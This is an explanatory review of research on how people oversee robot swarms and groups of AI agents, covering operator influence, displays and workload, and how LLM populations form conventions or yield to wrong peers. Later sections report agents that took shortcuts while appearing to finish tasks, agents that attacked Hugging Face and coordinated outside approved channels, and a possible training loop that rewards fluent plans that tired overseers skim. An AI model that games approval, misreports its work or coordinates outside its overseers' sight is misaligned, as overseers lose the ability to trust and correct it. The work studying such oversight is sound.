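The delay made people wait between commands, and the swarm held together better. But people found fewer targets because they were steering with old information. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) later summarised the experiment as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. The original results support this for the swarm's cohesion but not for the number of targets found. The results with the predictive display are better evidence that many commands were unnecessary, since people using it gave about a third fewer commands than people with no delay and found almost as many targets.

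In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence and proved that it applies to a class of linear systems. Their co-author Sycara (2016) sets out the definition in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. Given a command, a measure of performance and the rules that govern how the swarm's state changes, a state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

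For example, suppose an operator has told some tightly bunched robots to spread out until they are 20 metres apart, and then learns that they should be only 10 metres apart. Their spacing x follows:

dx/dt = 0.1 × (target − x)

If the operator sends the new target of 10 metres at once, the robots take ln(100)/0.1, or 46 seconds, to get within 10 centimetres of it. They spread out twice as fast at first when they are aiming for 20 metres, so they are 10 metres apart after ln(2)/0.1, or about seven seconds. That is the best time to send the command, because it keeps them there and saves 39 seconds compared with sending it at once. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the robots overshoot to 17.3 metres and need 63 seconds in total.

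According to Sycara, every stable linear system whose rules stay fixed exhibits neglect benevolence, and a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. In one of her illustrations, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a delayed command brought all of them there. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to approximate the best moment to give a command. Displays that show how far the robots have converged can help. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, the accuracy of its heading and how well it is holding together.

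These results are about movement and only partly apply to choices between options. A stable linear system always ends up where the latest command sends it, so bad timing in the spacing example only delays the result. A swarm that copies majorities can get locked into the wrong option, and inserted robots have the most influence before that happens. An operator with good reason to favour an option should therefore act early, then see how the group responds before adding more pressure.

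### Sharing control through a hub

An operator who can override every agent becomes a single point of failure in a group that otherwise has none. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the swarm instead treat the operator's input as additional information and combine it with what the robots find. The robots in the paper follow bee-like rules and exchange most of their information at a central hub. The operator learns about them mainly from their reports there and the directions in which they leave.

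Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 such robots without an operator, 30 times in each of ten environments. In the easiest environment, 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In two others, only 8.8% and 3.3% did, while about 70% committed to a worse site closer to the hub. Traps caught robots in every environment, including 40% of them in one. A person who knew about the distant site or the traps could have helped. The paper proposes a design for such help but reports no experiment with people.

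In this design, the operator places virtual beacons that attract or repel exploring robots. Robots sometimes ignore a beacon, each beacon expires, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck in one place, and make it hard for a mistaken one to stop robots from discovering a better site. The swarm can also correct the operator's knowledge. If robots that leave in a certain direction keep failing to return, the hub can warn the operator of danger there.

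It is difficult to decide how strong a beacon should be. Crandall and colleagues imagine an operator who learns of a coming threat to the hub's location that the robots cannot detect, and who places an attracting beacon outside the threatened area. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and may settle on a poor site, but if it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site that is still in danger. A repelling beacon over the threatened area might work better, because the operator knows only where the hub should not be.

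How a command spreads also affects its strength. Sycara compares robots that recognise a leader's instruction and pass it on with robots that just average the leader's behaviour with everyone else's. In her example, the instruction spread through the swarm in 20 steps when robots passed it on and 4,000 when they averaged. Passing instructions on makes the swarm follow the operator's intention faster and more accurately, but averaging makes it more tolerant of errors.

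### How the best level of influence depends on information

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested different amounts of influence on a similar simulated swarm. Thirty-six participants each supervised 100 robots in three runs of up to 16 minutes, trying to get the swarm to choose the best site. The participants used beacons to attract robots exploring nearby and call others out from the hub.

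One group of 12 people could have eight beacons active at once, and another could have only one. A third group had one beacon and a limiter, a program that let only one to five robots at a time answer a beacon in any given direction. Everyone did three runs, each with a different map. One map was accurate, one left out the best site and some others, and one showed the wrong quality for most or all sites. The display also showed the robots' reports, so people could check the map against them.

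Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs. Ashcraft and colleagues also tested a stubborn program that always placed beacons on the site the map rated highest, whatever the robots reported. The table gives the number of runs in which the swarm chose the best site:

| Operator and map | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, accurate map | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
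| Person, best site missing | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Person, wrong qualities | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Stubborn program, accurate map | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Stubborn program, best site missing | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Stubborn program, wrong qualities | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

People with a wrong map did best with eight beacons. Those with eight beacons were more inclined to send robots exploring and check the map against what they found, so they used their influence to correct their own information as well as the swarm's search. The stubborn program, by contrast, did better with the limiter when its map was wrong, as one might expect if a misinformed operator does less damage with less influence.

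With an accurate map, people had less to check, and eight beacons did harm mainly by preventing a decision. Four of the 12 runs ended without one, and only two ended with a wrong choice. Operators who kept placing beacons could prevent enough robots from supporting any one site, much as repeated headings stop a swarm from settling. The limiter left people with too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. It had been the best setting in tests with a simulated operator that learned from the robots' reports but was the worst with people, so designers should not rely on simulated operators alone.

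Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that low influence works better with good information and high influence with poor information, but their statistics support a weaker claim. The effect of influence depended significantly on the quality of the map (p = 0.024), but the difference between one beacon and eight was not significant for any of the three maps. With only 12 runs in each cell, the experiment is stronger evidence that the right amount of influence varies with map quality than that any particular setting is best.

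Even "low" influence had a strong effect. With one beacon and a faulty map, the stubborn program got the best site in only one of 60 runs, far below what the swarm achieved alone. The experiment varied only the operator's information, so, like the drone experiment, it doesn't show how people would cope with robots that consistently misjudged the sites.

How much an operator can correct depends on the quality of the swarm's own information. In separate simulations without an operator, Ashcraft and colleagues placed poor sites between the hub and the better ones. Robots returned to report the first site they encountered, so they often never reached the better sites, and the swarm's success rate fell from 95% to 55%. An operator who knows that the better sites exist can help much more when poor sites lie in the way.

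### Why a fixed level is a compromise

Suppose a swarm choosing between two sites is right 70% of the time and its operator is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 56% of decisions, only the operator in 24%, and only the swarm in 14%. If the operator wins a disagreement with probability w, the final choice is right with probability:

0.56 + 0.24w + 0.14(1 − w) = 0.70 + 0.10w

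Full control (w = 1) gives 80% accuracy. The operator corrects every error that only the swarm makes but gets wrong the 14% of decisions that only the swarm would have got right. Every other fixed level of control is less accurate, and if the swarm were more accurate than the operator, any operator influence would reduce accuracy.

The operator and the swarm together can be more accurate than either alone only by finding out who is right when they disagree, which happens in 38% of these decisions. If they investigated only those decisions and always found the right answer, they would be right 94% of the time. In the other 6%, both are wrong, and that share grows if the operator and the agents rely on the same faulty source.

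Ashcraft and colleagues simulated an operator who knew about an excellent site but not about the traps around it, and who kept trying to attract robots there. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator used weak beacons, which affected only robots exploring nearby, and at least 80% when the beacons also called robots out from the hub.

### The case for strong control

Human control is useful for more than improving the group's accuracy. Someone has to answer for what the group does, and it is hard to hold a person responsible for an outcome they could not change. The agents may also lack values that matter to the decision. A swarm might measure a site's size and distance perfectly but have no way to detect that using it would endanger the people living next to it.

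But these are reasons to give a person control over the goals and the final decision, not over every step of the search. Crandall and colleagues suggest letting the operator change how much weight the robots give to a site's distance, safety or size, while the robots still measure these qualities. They warn that the swarm cannot correct a bad choice of weights, because it has no model of the strategy behind that choice. Ashcraft and colleagues found that people spent most of their time getting the swarm to converge. Their results suggest that giving people the final choice would have saved considerable time with little effect on accuracy. The "decide" command did roughly this for the drone operators.

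Designers can also make the amount of influence adjustable. Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, add the operator's input u to the direction d that each drone would otherwise take:

d′ = d + αu

At α = 0, the operator has no influence. If a drone would go north on its own and the operator pushes east with equal strength, the drone turns 27° from north at α = 0.5, 45° at α = 1 and 79° at α = 5. In a demonstration, one supervisor used this method to guide 16 simulated drones through a narrow canyon that they could not cross on their own. The demonstration did not compare different levels of influence.

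Averaging works better for directions than for choices. If the swarm favours one gap in a canyon wall and the operator favours another, the average of the two directions may lead into the rock between them. Giving more influence to whoever knows more also requires a way to tell who that is. The limiter was meant to do this by tracking which robots had returned to the hub, but it failed with people. Letting operators set their own influence is simpler, but someone who is confidently wrong will set it too high. If the group has time, an independent check of the disputed option avoids having to decide in advance whom to trust.

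### Switching between central and distributed control

Agents can also change how centralised the group is while it works. In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) simulated 25 agents that had to find and observe events in a 100-metre square. Under distributed control, agents wandered at random, went to events they noticed and reported to the operator separately. Under hierarchical control, an agent that detected enough events nearby became a team leader. It sent the members' reports to the operator as one message and moved the least useful members to better positions.

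In a hybrid version, an agent formed a team only if the number of nearby events reached a set threshold, and otherwise handled them alone. The median time before an agent reached an event was 42.1 seconds under distributed control, 34.0 under hierarchical control and 26.4 under the hybrid. According to the paper's summary, the hybrid beat the centralised system by 19.2%, but in the results that figure is the advantage of hierarchical over distributed control. The hybrid's advantage over hierarchical control was 22%.

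The hybrid did better because agents waited to form teams until they had more evidence of where events were likely to occur. Under purely hierarchical control, early teams often formed in the wrong places and took time to move. But if the threshold was too high, agents worked alone for too long and lost the benefit of coordination. Larger swarms may take longer to organise themselves. With 25 agents, the number working in teams levelled off within 1,000 time steps, but with 100 agents in a proportionally larger area, this took 6,000.

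Kelly and colleagues estimated the operator's workload by counting the messages sent to them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person could supervise such a swarm. The agents also switched according to their own local rule, not on the operator's order. An operator would need to know which agents belonged to a team at any moment, because instructions to a team's leader would not reach agents working alone.

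People may want to switch their own controls in a similar way. In an experiment in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants herded a simulated swarm by steering directly or by giving higher-level movement commands. Steering directly gave them more control but took more mental effort. Participants suggested a system where they would normally give higher-level commands but could steer directly if the swarm split or scattered.

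## What one person can watch

To steer a group decision, an operator has to know which options have support, how that support is changing and whether the options deserve it. If the screen shows every agent, the operator has to work this out from hundreds of moving dots. A summary is quicker to read, but its designers have to decide in advance what the operator will need.

### Individual agents or a summary

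*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on the task in which one operator supervises four collectives of 200 simulated drones. The individual display drew all 800 drones as dots, yellow if uncommitted, green if they favoured a site and blue if committed to one. The summary display drew each collective as a box instead of showing its drones. The box had four quadrants, one for each state a drone could be in, and a quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site had a green half for its value and a blue half for its support. Both displays offered exact figures in pop-up windows.

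Twenty-eight people used each display, with drones that followed M2, the rules corrected for distance. During the task, the experimenters tested their awareness by asking, for example, which collectives were investigating site 3 or whether support for site 1 would fall.

| Measure | Individual display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% |
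| Best site chosen without an operator | 74% | 75% |
| Mean decision time | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 62 | 57 |

Operators who could see every drone made barely better choices than the drones did alone, although they saved about half a minute per decision. They did worst on the simplest questions, about what was happening at that moment, answering 59% correctly, compared with 92% for people using the summary.

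People were not randomly assigned to the two displays. Those with the summary display were the Vanderbilt volunteers from the drone experiment, and half of them had already spent 20 minutes on the task with M1, the uncorrected rules. Those with the individual display were at Oregon State University and used M2 first. Practice may explain part of the gap, although the Vanderbilt volunteers were less aware of what was happening when they used M3, which came last.

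It is unclear whether the summary made the work easier. Its workload score was five points better, but only because people using it thought they had performed better. The questionnaire's other five parts add up to almost the same total for both displays, and people with the summary reported significantly more mental demand. They may have had to work harder to picture what the drones were doing.

The summary could also mislead. A few drones got lost when their hub moved and never received the order to abandon a site, so the display still counted them as supporters. Roundtree and colleagues suspect this is why some operators repeated an order that had already worked. Operators also kept opening the pop-up windows, perhaps because they preferred numbers to shades of blue.

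Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) tested each display with both M2 and M3 in a follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, and no single combination was best on every measure. The right display also depends on what the operator is trying to find out. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) report that people in their earlier research preferred heatmaps for large swarms and urgent tasks, but views of individual drones for finding faults. An overseer of a group decision probably needs a summary that tracks support among the agents and a way to see the detail behind any part of it.

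Neither display for the four collectives distinguished agents that had inspected a site from agents that were copying others, and a simple count of supporters doesn't either. This mattered little in that case, because every drone that favoured a site went back to reassess it.

### What experts would ask

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) surveyed 26 swarm experts online about what they would want a swarm to explain. The experts read about drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one case the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested causes and wrote the questions they would ask to find the fault.

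Of the 57 questions the researchers counted, 18 were about consensus, such as how many robots had detected a casualty and what percentage of them agreed. Another 14 were about the swarm's route, and the rest covered scheduling, communication, hardware and design. One expert asked whether any opinion was dominant and how it would evolve. A graph of support over time would help answer that and show an operator whether a lead was growing or fading.

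The experts also saw drawbacks to explanations. Reading one takes time in an emergency, and explaining a decision gets harder as more agents contribute to it. If communication with the robots is poor, an explanation may be out of date when it arrives, and one expert thought withholding it might then be better. About three-quarters of the experts worked in academia, so their answers are a better guide to what developers need for debugging than to what helps an operator under pressure.

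### More detail, fewer decisions

Abioye and colleagues measured the drawbacks of giving people more detail. They had 120 people direct simulated drones over a park and decide whether the objects in the drones' images were human casualties. Some had only low-resolution images, while others could send a drone back for a sharper one, which took time.

People who saw only low-resolution images classified 720 of them, 73% correctly. Those who could ask for sharper images classified 656, 87% correctly. They asked in 47% of cases and were about as accurate when they asked (88%) as when they did not (86%), presumably because they asked mainly when they were unsure. This suggests that operators can often tell when they need more detail, which is encouraging for displays that provide it on request.

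Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed about equally well overall, but their combined score gives speed twice as much weight as accuracy. The people who could ask for sharper images dismissed 49 real casualties, compared with 83 in the other group. They also examined fewer casualties in the time available, so the share of all casualties they correctly identified was no higher. But a casualty nobody has examined can still be found if the search goes on, whereas a rescue team is unlikely to return for one the operator has ruled out.

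The option of sharper images raised people's average workload rating from 4.1 to 4.8 and their trust in the swarm from 2.2 to 2.5. People with and without the option had the same drones searching in the same way, so the extra trust came from the better images. A clear display could likewise lead an operator to trust a group of agents that decides badly.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The evidence from real robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent drones and wheeled robots into mock towns to gather intelligence, then find and secure a target. Printed tags stood for buildings, civilians, explosives and enemies, and some could disable a robot. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two people who took turns commanding one team's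 swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, the commander on duty had 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which took the same orders.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town, which they could turn and enlarge. Robots working on the same task appeared as a group. The commander could point to a building and choose a search, and software then picked suitable robots nearby. The team had also written plans in advance and tested them in simulation, so the commander could often just start the next phase. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

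In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, another team describes a similar approach. Its system, tested at the same exercise, was meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues used sensors to record the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, a program used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or above counting as overload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but for only a few minutes at a time.

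A person's average workload can be low and still peak when the group goes wrong. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which people directed robots through a language model while sensors tracked their heart rate and skin response. Participants were less stressed when the robots completed a sequence of tasks alone than when a task failed and the participants had to step in. The number of robots that need help at once may therefore be a better measure of workload than the number on the screen.

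The 3.2% figure is also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Someone commanding a swarm through a headset relies heavily on vision, and a fixed average can't show when there is too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values around the average.

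Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, managed the hardware and watched for safety problems. The commanders completed their missions, so a trained expert with a support team can direct about a hundred robots. However, the sensors measured how hard the commanders were working, which doesn't show how often they overlooked a mistake.

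### When the number of agents changes

The number of agents can change during a mission as some fail and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips, each with 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

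After the number of drones fell by two, for example from ten to eight, people rated their workload as high as, or higher than, did people who had seen the lower number twice in a row. After the number rose by two, they rated their workload the same as or lower than if it had not changed. These differences disappeared for changes of eight or more, but accuracy fell after increases of that size and improved after decreases of that size.

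Hunt and colleagues believe that the effort of watching a larger swarm lingers after the swarm shrinks a little, and that a big change resets it. A simpler possible explanation for the small changes is that people tend to give a rating close to their last one, which would make their ratings too high after a decrease and too low after an increase. Several participants said they felt relieved when the number fell, but this doesn't clearly support either explanation. The effects were modest, and the task was much simpler than supervising a mission. Still, an operator who is struggling with 20 agents may not feel much better with 18, and a manager who wants to add a dozen might do better to add a few at a time.

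### Whether there is a maximum number

Davenport, who would outlaw large swarms, estimates that even a team of people can follow "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. The argument draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that how well communities govern shared resources depends above all on how easily they can monitor the use of those resources. Davenport thinks people have to monitor the agents, though some researchers hope that agents will monitor one another.

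Davenport cites no experiment for the figure of ten, and the swarm research contradicts it as a general limit. People with the summary display answered 90% of questions about 800 drones correctly, and the OFFSET commanders directed about a hundred robots. Hunt and colleagues point out that the size of swarm one person can supervise varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal limit is impractical.

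How much one person can follow depends on how much the agents do as well as how many there are. A person who read one message every ten seconds throughout OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, without sleeping, would have read about 1.2% of the 2.7 million messages. But each of the 10,000 agents sent only about three messages an hour, so the same reader could keep up with more than a hundred of them. Reading the messages would still not reveal everything those agents did, since agents also reason, run code and change files between messages.

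Davenport's case is stronger for agents like these than for drones. A drone in the experiment could be in only four states and support only the sites on the map, and the operator had three commands, so the designers could fit nearly everything that mattered into a few coloured boxes. An agent that writes code and uses the internet can do things that no designer listed, and a summary designed in advance has no place to show them. A summary that covered only approved channels would also have missed how the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated.

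A cap on the number of agents would be easy to state and fairly easy to check, and it would limit the damage a single shared error could do. But ten agents with passwords and internet access could be harder to oversee than thousands working on a proof in a sealed system, and a company could avoid the cap by splitting its agents into many smaller groups. A rule about what agents may do, and through which channels, would address the difficulty of oversight more directly. It would let a group grow as long as a person could still see every kind of action the group could take.

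### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Even if one person can follow a large group today, they may get worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, usually for something harmless, people stop reading what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator has for the rare occasions when it fails.

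Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger specific to AI. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They also respond to the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that better tools are part of the solution, but people rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more.

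In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach similar conclusions, partly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where agents sometimes seemed to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They argue that people can intervene in time only if they know what a system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it, so a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax. Passi is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

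In the drone experiment, operators gave fewer commands with M2 than with M3 but kept better track of the drones, which is some evidence against the idea that people lose track when a group does more by itself. However, each trial lasted only about 20 minutes, and the experimenters' questions, roughly one a minute, may have kept people alert. None of the swarm experiments ran long enough to test whether skills fade over months. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for fading skills comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the effect on people who oversee groups of agents remains unmeasured.

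Several of their remedies are easy enough to try anyway. Overseers could take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Agents could present related actions together for one careful review instead of asking for approval at every step. Organisations could stop rewarding overseers for speed and make sure they don't benefit from approving the result.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. For a group decision, the operator could examine the evidence for each option and note a preference before seeing how many agents support each one. This would take longer, but a large majority would be less likely to sway the operator's judgement.

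Organisations could also plant known errors and count how many an overseer catches. Suppose an alert overseer catches 90% of them and a tired one 60%. If overseers had to rest after missing two of five planted errors, the rule would catch 66% of tired overseers but also 8% of alert ones. If they had to rest after missing six of 20, it would catch 87% of tired overseers and only 1% of alert ones. The test therefore needs a fair number of errors, but each one uses some of the attention the test is meant to protect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

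Planting an error in a group decision is harder than planting one in a document, because most of the agents have to come to support a bad option. To test an overseer, an organisation could replay recorded or simulated decisions in which the group went wrong and see whether the overseer notices before the group commits.

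## Conventions and consensus among language models

Language models can settle on a shared choice without a leader or a vote, and without knowing that they belong to a group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024) with a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. The names are arbitrary letters, so no choice is wrong, and the game isolates the agents' influence on one another. Other experiments give agents questions with right answers, which shows when that influence leads them to wrong answers.

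### How a shared name emerges

In the main experiments, 24 agents built on the same model chose from ten letters. For each game, a program picked two agents at random. Each agent saw the letters in random order, along with a record of its last five games, including both players' choices and the points it had won or lost. The two agents then chose at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points. The instructions described a single partner and didn't mention a group, so no agent had any reason to seek wider agreement.

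At first most games failed, since two agents choosing at random from ten letters match only 10% of the time. But agents kept using letters that had worked. In a version with two letters, agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed. A letter that succeeded by chance therefore appeared in more games and had more chances to succeed again. Several letters stayed about equally popular for a while, until one became dominant. With three of the four models, the group had a shared letter after about 15 rounds of games. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

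### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas chance alone would have made each win equally often. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 with no record of past games chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, but groups of these agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

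The bias came from how the agents responded to their records. Some agents chose M in their first game while their partner chose Q, then chose Q in their second game while their partner chose M. In their third game, they went back to M 84.8% of the time. Agents with the mirror-image record went back to Q only 45.1% of the time, though without a bias the two rates would have been equal. If the two records are equally common, agents with either record choose M about 70% of the time in their third game. Across all the likely records, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in that game. M therefore succeeded more often, which led agents to choose it again.

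Testing one agent's first choice would have missed this bias, and testing its second would have suggested a slight bias against M, because agents chose M only 48.7% of the time in their second game. A tester could instead check the model's response to every possible record. With two letters and a memory of five games, there are a manageable 4⁵ = 1,024 full records, but with ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion. The tester would also need to know how often each record occurs, which depends on what the other agents do.

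Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used less computation to simulate a group's behaviour. They extracted a model's probabilities for every record once, then simulated groups from the stored probabilities without running the model again. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Some groups of 24 agents strengthened a preference that single agents already had, some reversed it, and some developed a new one. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen or Phi converged on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama converged on "his".

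Group size also mattered. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more. As groups grew, one word became certain to win if the group agreed at all, but the size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Testing one agent or a small group can therefore miss a bias that appears in larger groups. The words were only labels in a matching game, so these results don't show that the models would discriminate in real decisions.

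### How many agents overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents that always chose the other. M was the letter that groups of every model tended to favour. This is how many committed agents it took to win over the whole group:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
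| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Each figure comes from three to ten runs, and for most of the models the committed agents had only 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed with more time. Even so, the differences are large. A designer of robot swarms can calculate such a threshold from the copying rule, but nobody wrote the rule that these agents follow, so an operator has to measure the threshold for each model and each choice.

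A correction may not last. An operator could move a Llama 3.1 group from M to Q by inserting ten committed agents, but the group would probably drift back once they left, because groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In a Llama 3 group, one faulty agent could overturn an agreement on Q, and the operator would need six committed agents to restore it.

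### When peers argue for a wrong answer

In many AI systems, one agent consults several others and then decides on behalf of the user. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how far five peers could sway such an agent. Each peer gave an answer with a one-sentence reason, and the researchers instructed from zero to all five of them to argue for the same wrong answer. The deciding agent saw the question and all five replies.

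The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from a test of social bias. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer. For the others, the right response is that the passage doesn't give the answer. The peers always ran GPT-4o, and the deciding agent ran either GPT-4o or o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer not in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer not in passage |
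|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 83% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 24% | 72% | 28% |

One or two wrong peers had little effect on the deciding agent, but a wrong majority did affect it. The agent still did better than a simple count of its peers' answers, which would have been wrong whenever three or more argued for the wrong answer. Reasoning helped the agent resist wrong peers when the passage contained the answer, but helped little otherwise.

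Part of this may be obedience rather than conformity. The agent was told to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain it, which encourages deference. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026. The results still give developers reason to word such instructions carefully.

The content of the messages mattered as well as their number. When a single wrong peer gave three paragraphs of reasons instead of one sentence, the accuracy of an agent running Qwen2.5 14B fell by about ten points on questions whose answers were in an accompanying passage. Agents were sometimes more easily misled by peers from their own model family. On a test of academic knowledge, an agent running Qwen2.5 7B scored 25.2% with three wrong peers running GPT-4o and 22.6% with three running Qwen2.5 14B, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The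 gap is small, and the pattern held in several tasks but not all.

### What a few extreme agents do to a population

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, simulated 104 agents and instructed some, usually five, to take the most extreme position on every question and never change it. The agents discussed a scenario for up to five rounds and rated their views from 1 to 7. In an election scenario, average ratings moved towards the extremists' position by 2.8 to 2.9 points in groups running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 in groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

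These figures may greatly overstate the extremists' influence. Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey before the discussion and ran no discussions without extremists for comparison. In a financial-crisis scenario, average ratings shifted by 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. Those averages include the extremists, who always answered 7, so the other agents ended at about 6.37 with one extremist and 6.34 with ten. Either a single extremist was enough to shift the others as far as they would go, or discussing a crisis led these agents to give more alarmed answers whether or not extremists took part.

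A separate experiment did include a comparison without extremists. The agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Adding extremists that always defected reduced cooperation among GPT-5.5 agents from 95% to 83%. Five defectors among 104 agents would lower the rate only to about 91% if nobody else changed, so the others must have cooperated less too, about 87% of the time. This effect on the other agents is far smaller than the opinion ratings suggest.

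### Why adding agents lowered accuracy

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent only a small piece of a country's flag and had the agents work out the country by talking to each other. Because the researchers knew the answer and chose what each agent saw, they could tell whether a group lacked the evidence or had it and failed to use it.

In the basic version of the flag game, agents running GPT-4o talked in random pairs. One agent named a country, in some versions with a reason, and the other stored the message in a memory that held eight. The researchers tried groups of 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell. Pavlova told Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, that the researchers had expected accuracy to level off as groups grew.

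In one example, the hidden flag was France's, which has vertical stripes of blue, white and red. Peru's are red, white and red, so a piece showing only red and white fits both countries. Four agents didn't have enough decisive evidence between them. Sixteen agreed on France, but sixty-four split between France and Peru because the extra agents brought more support for both answers.

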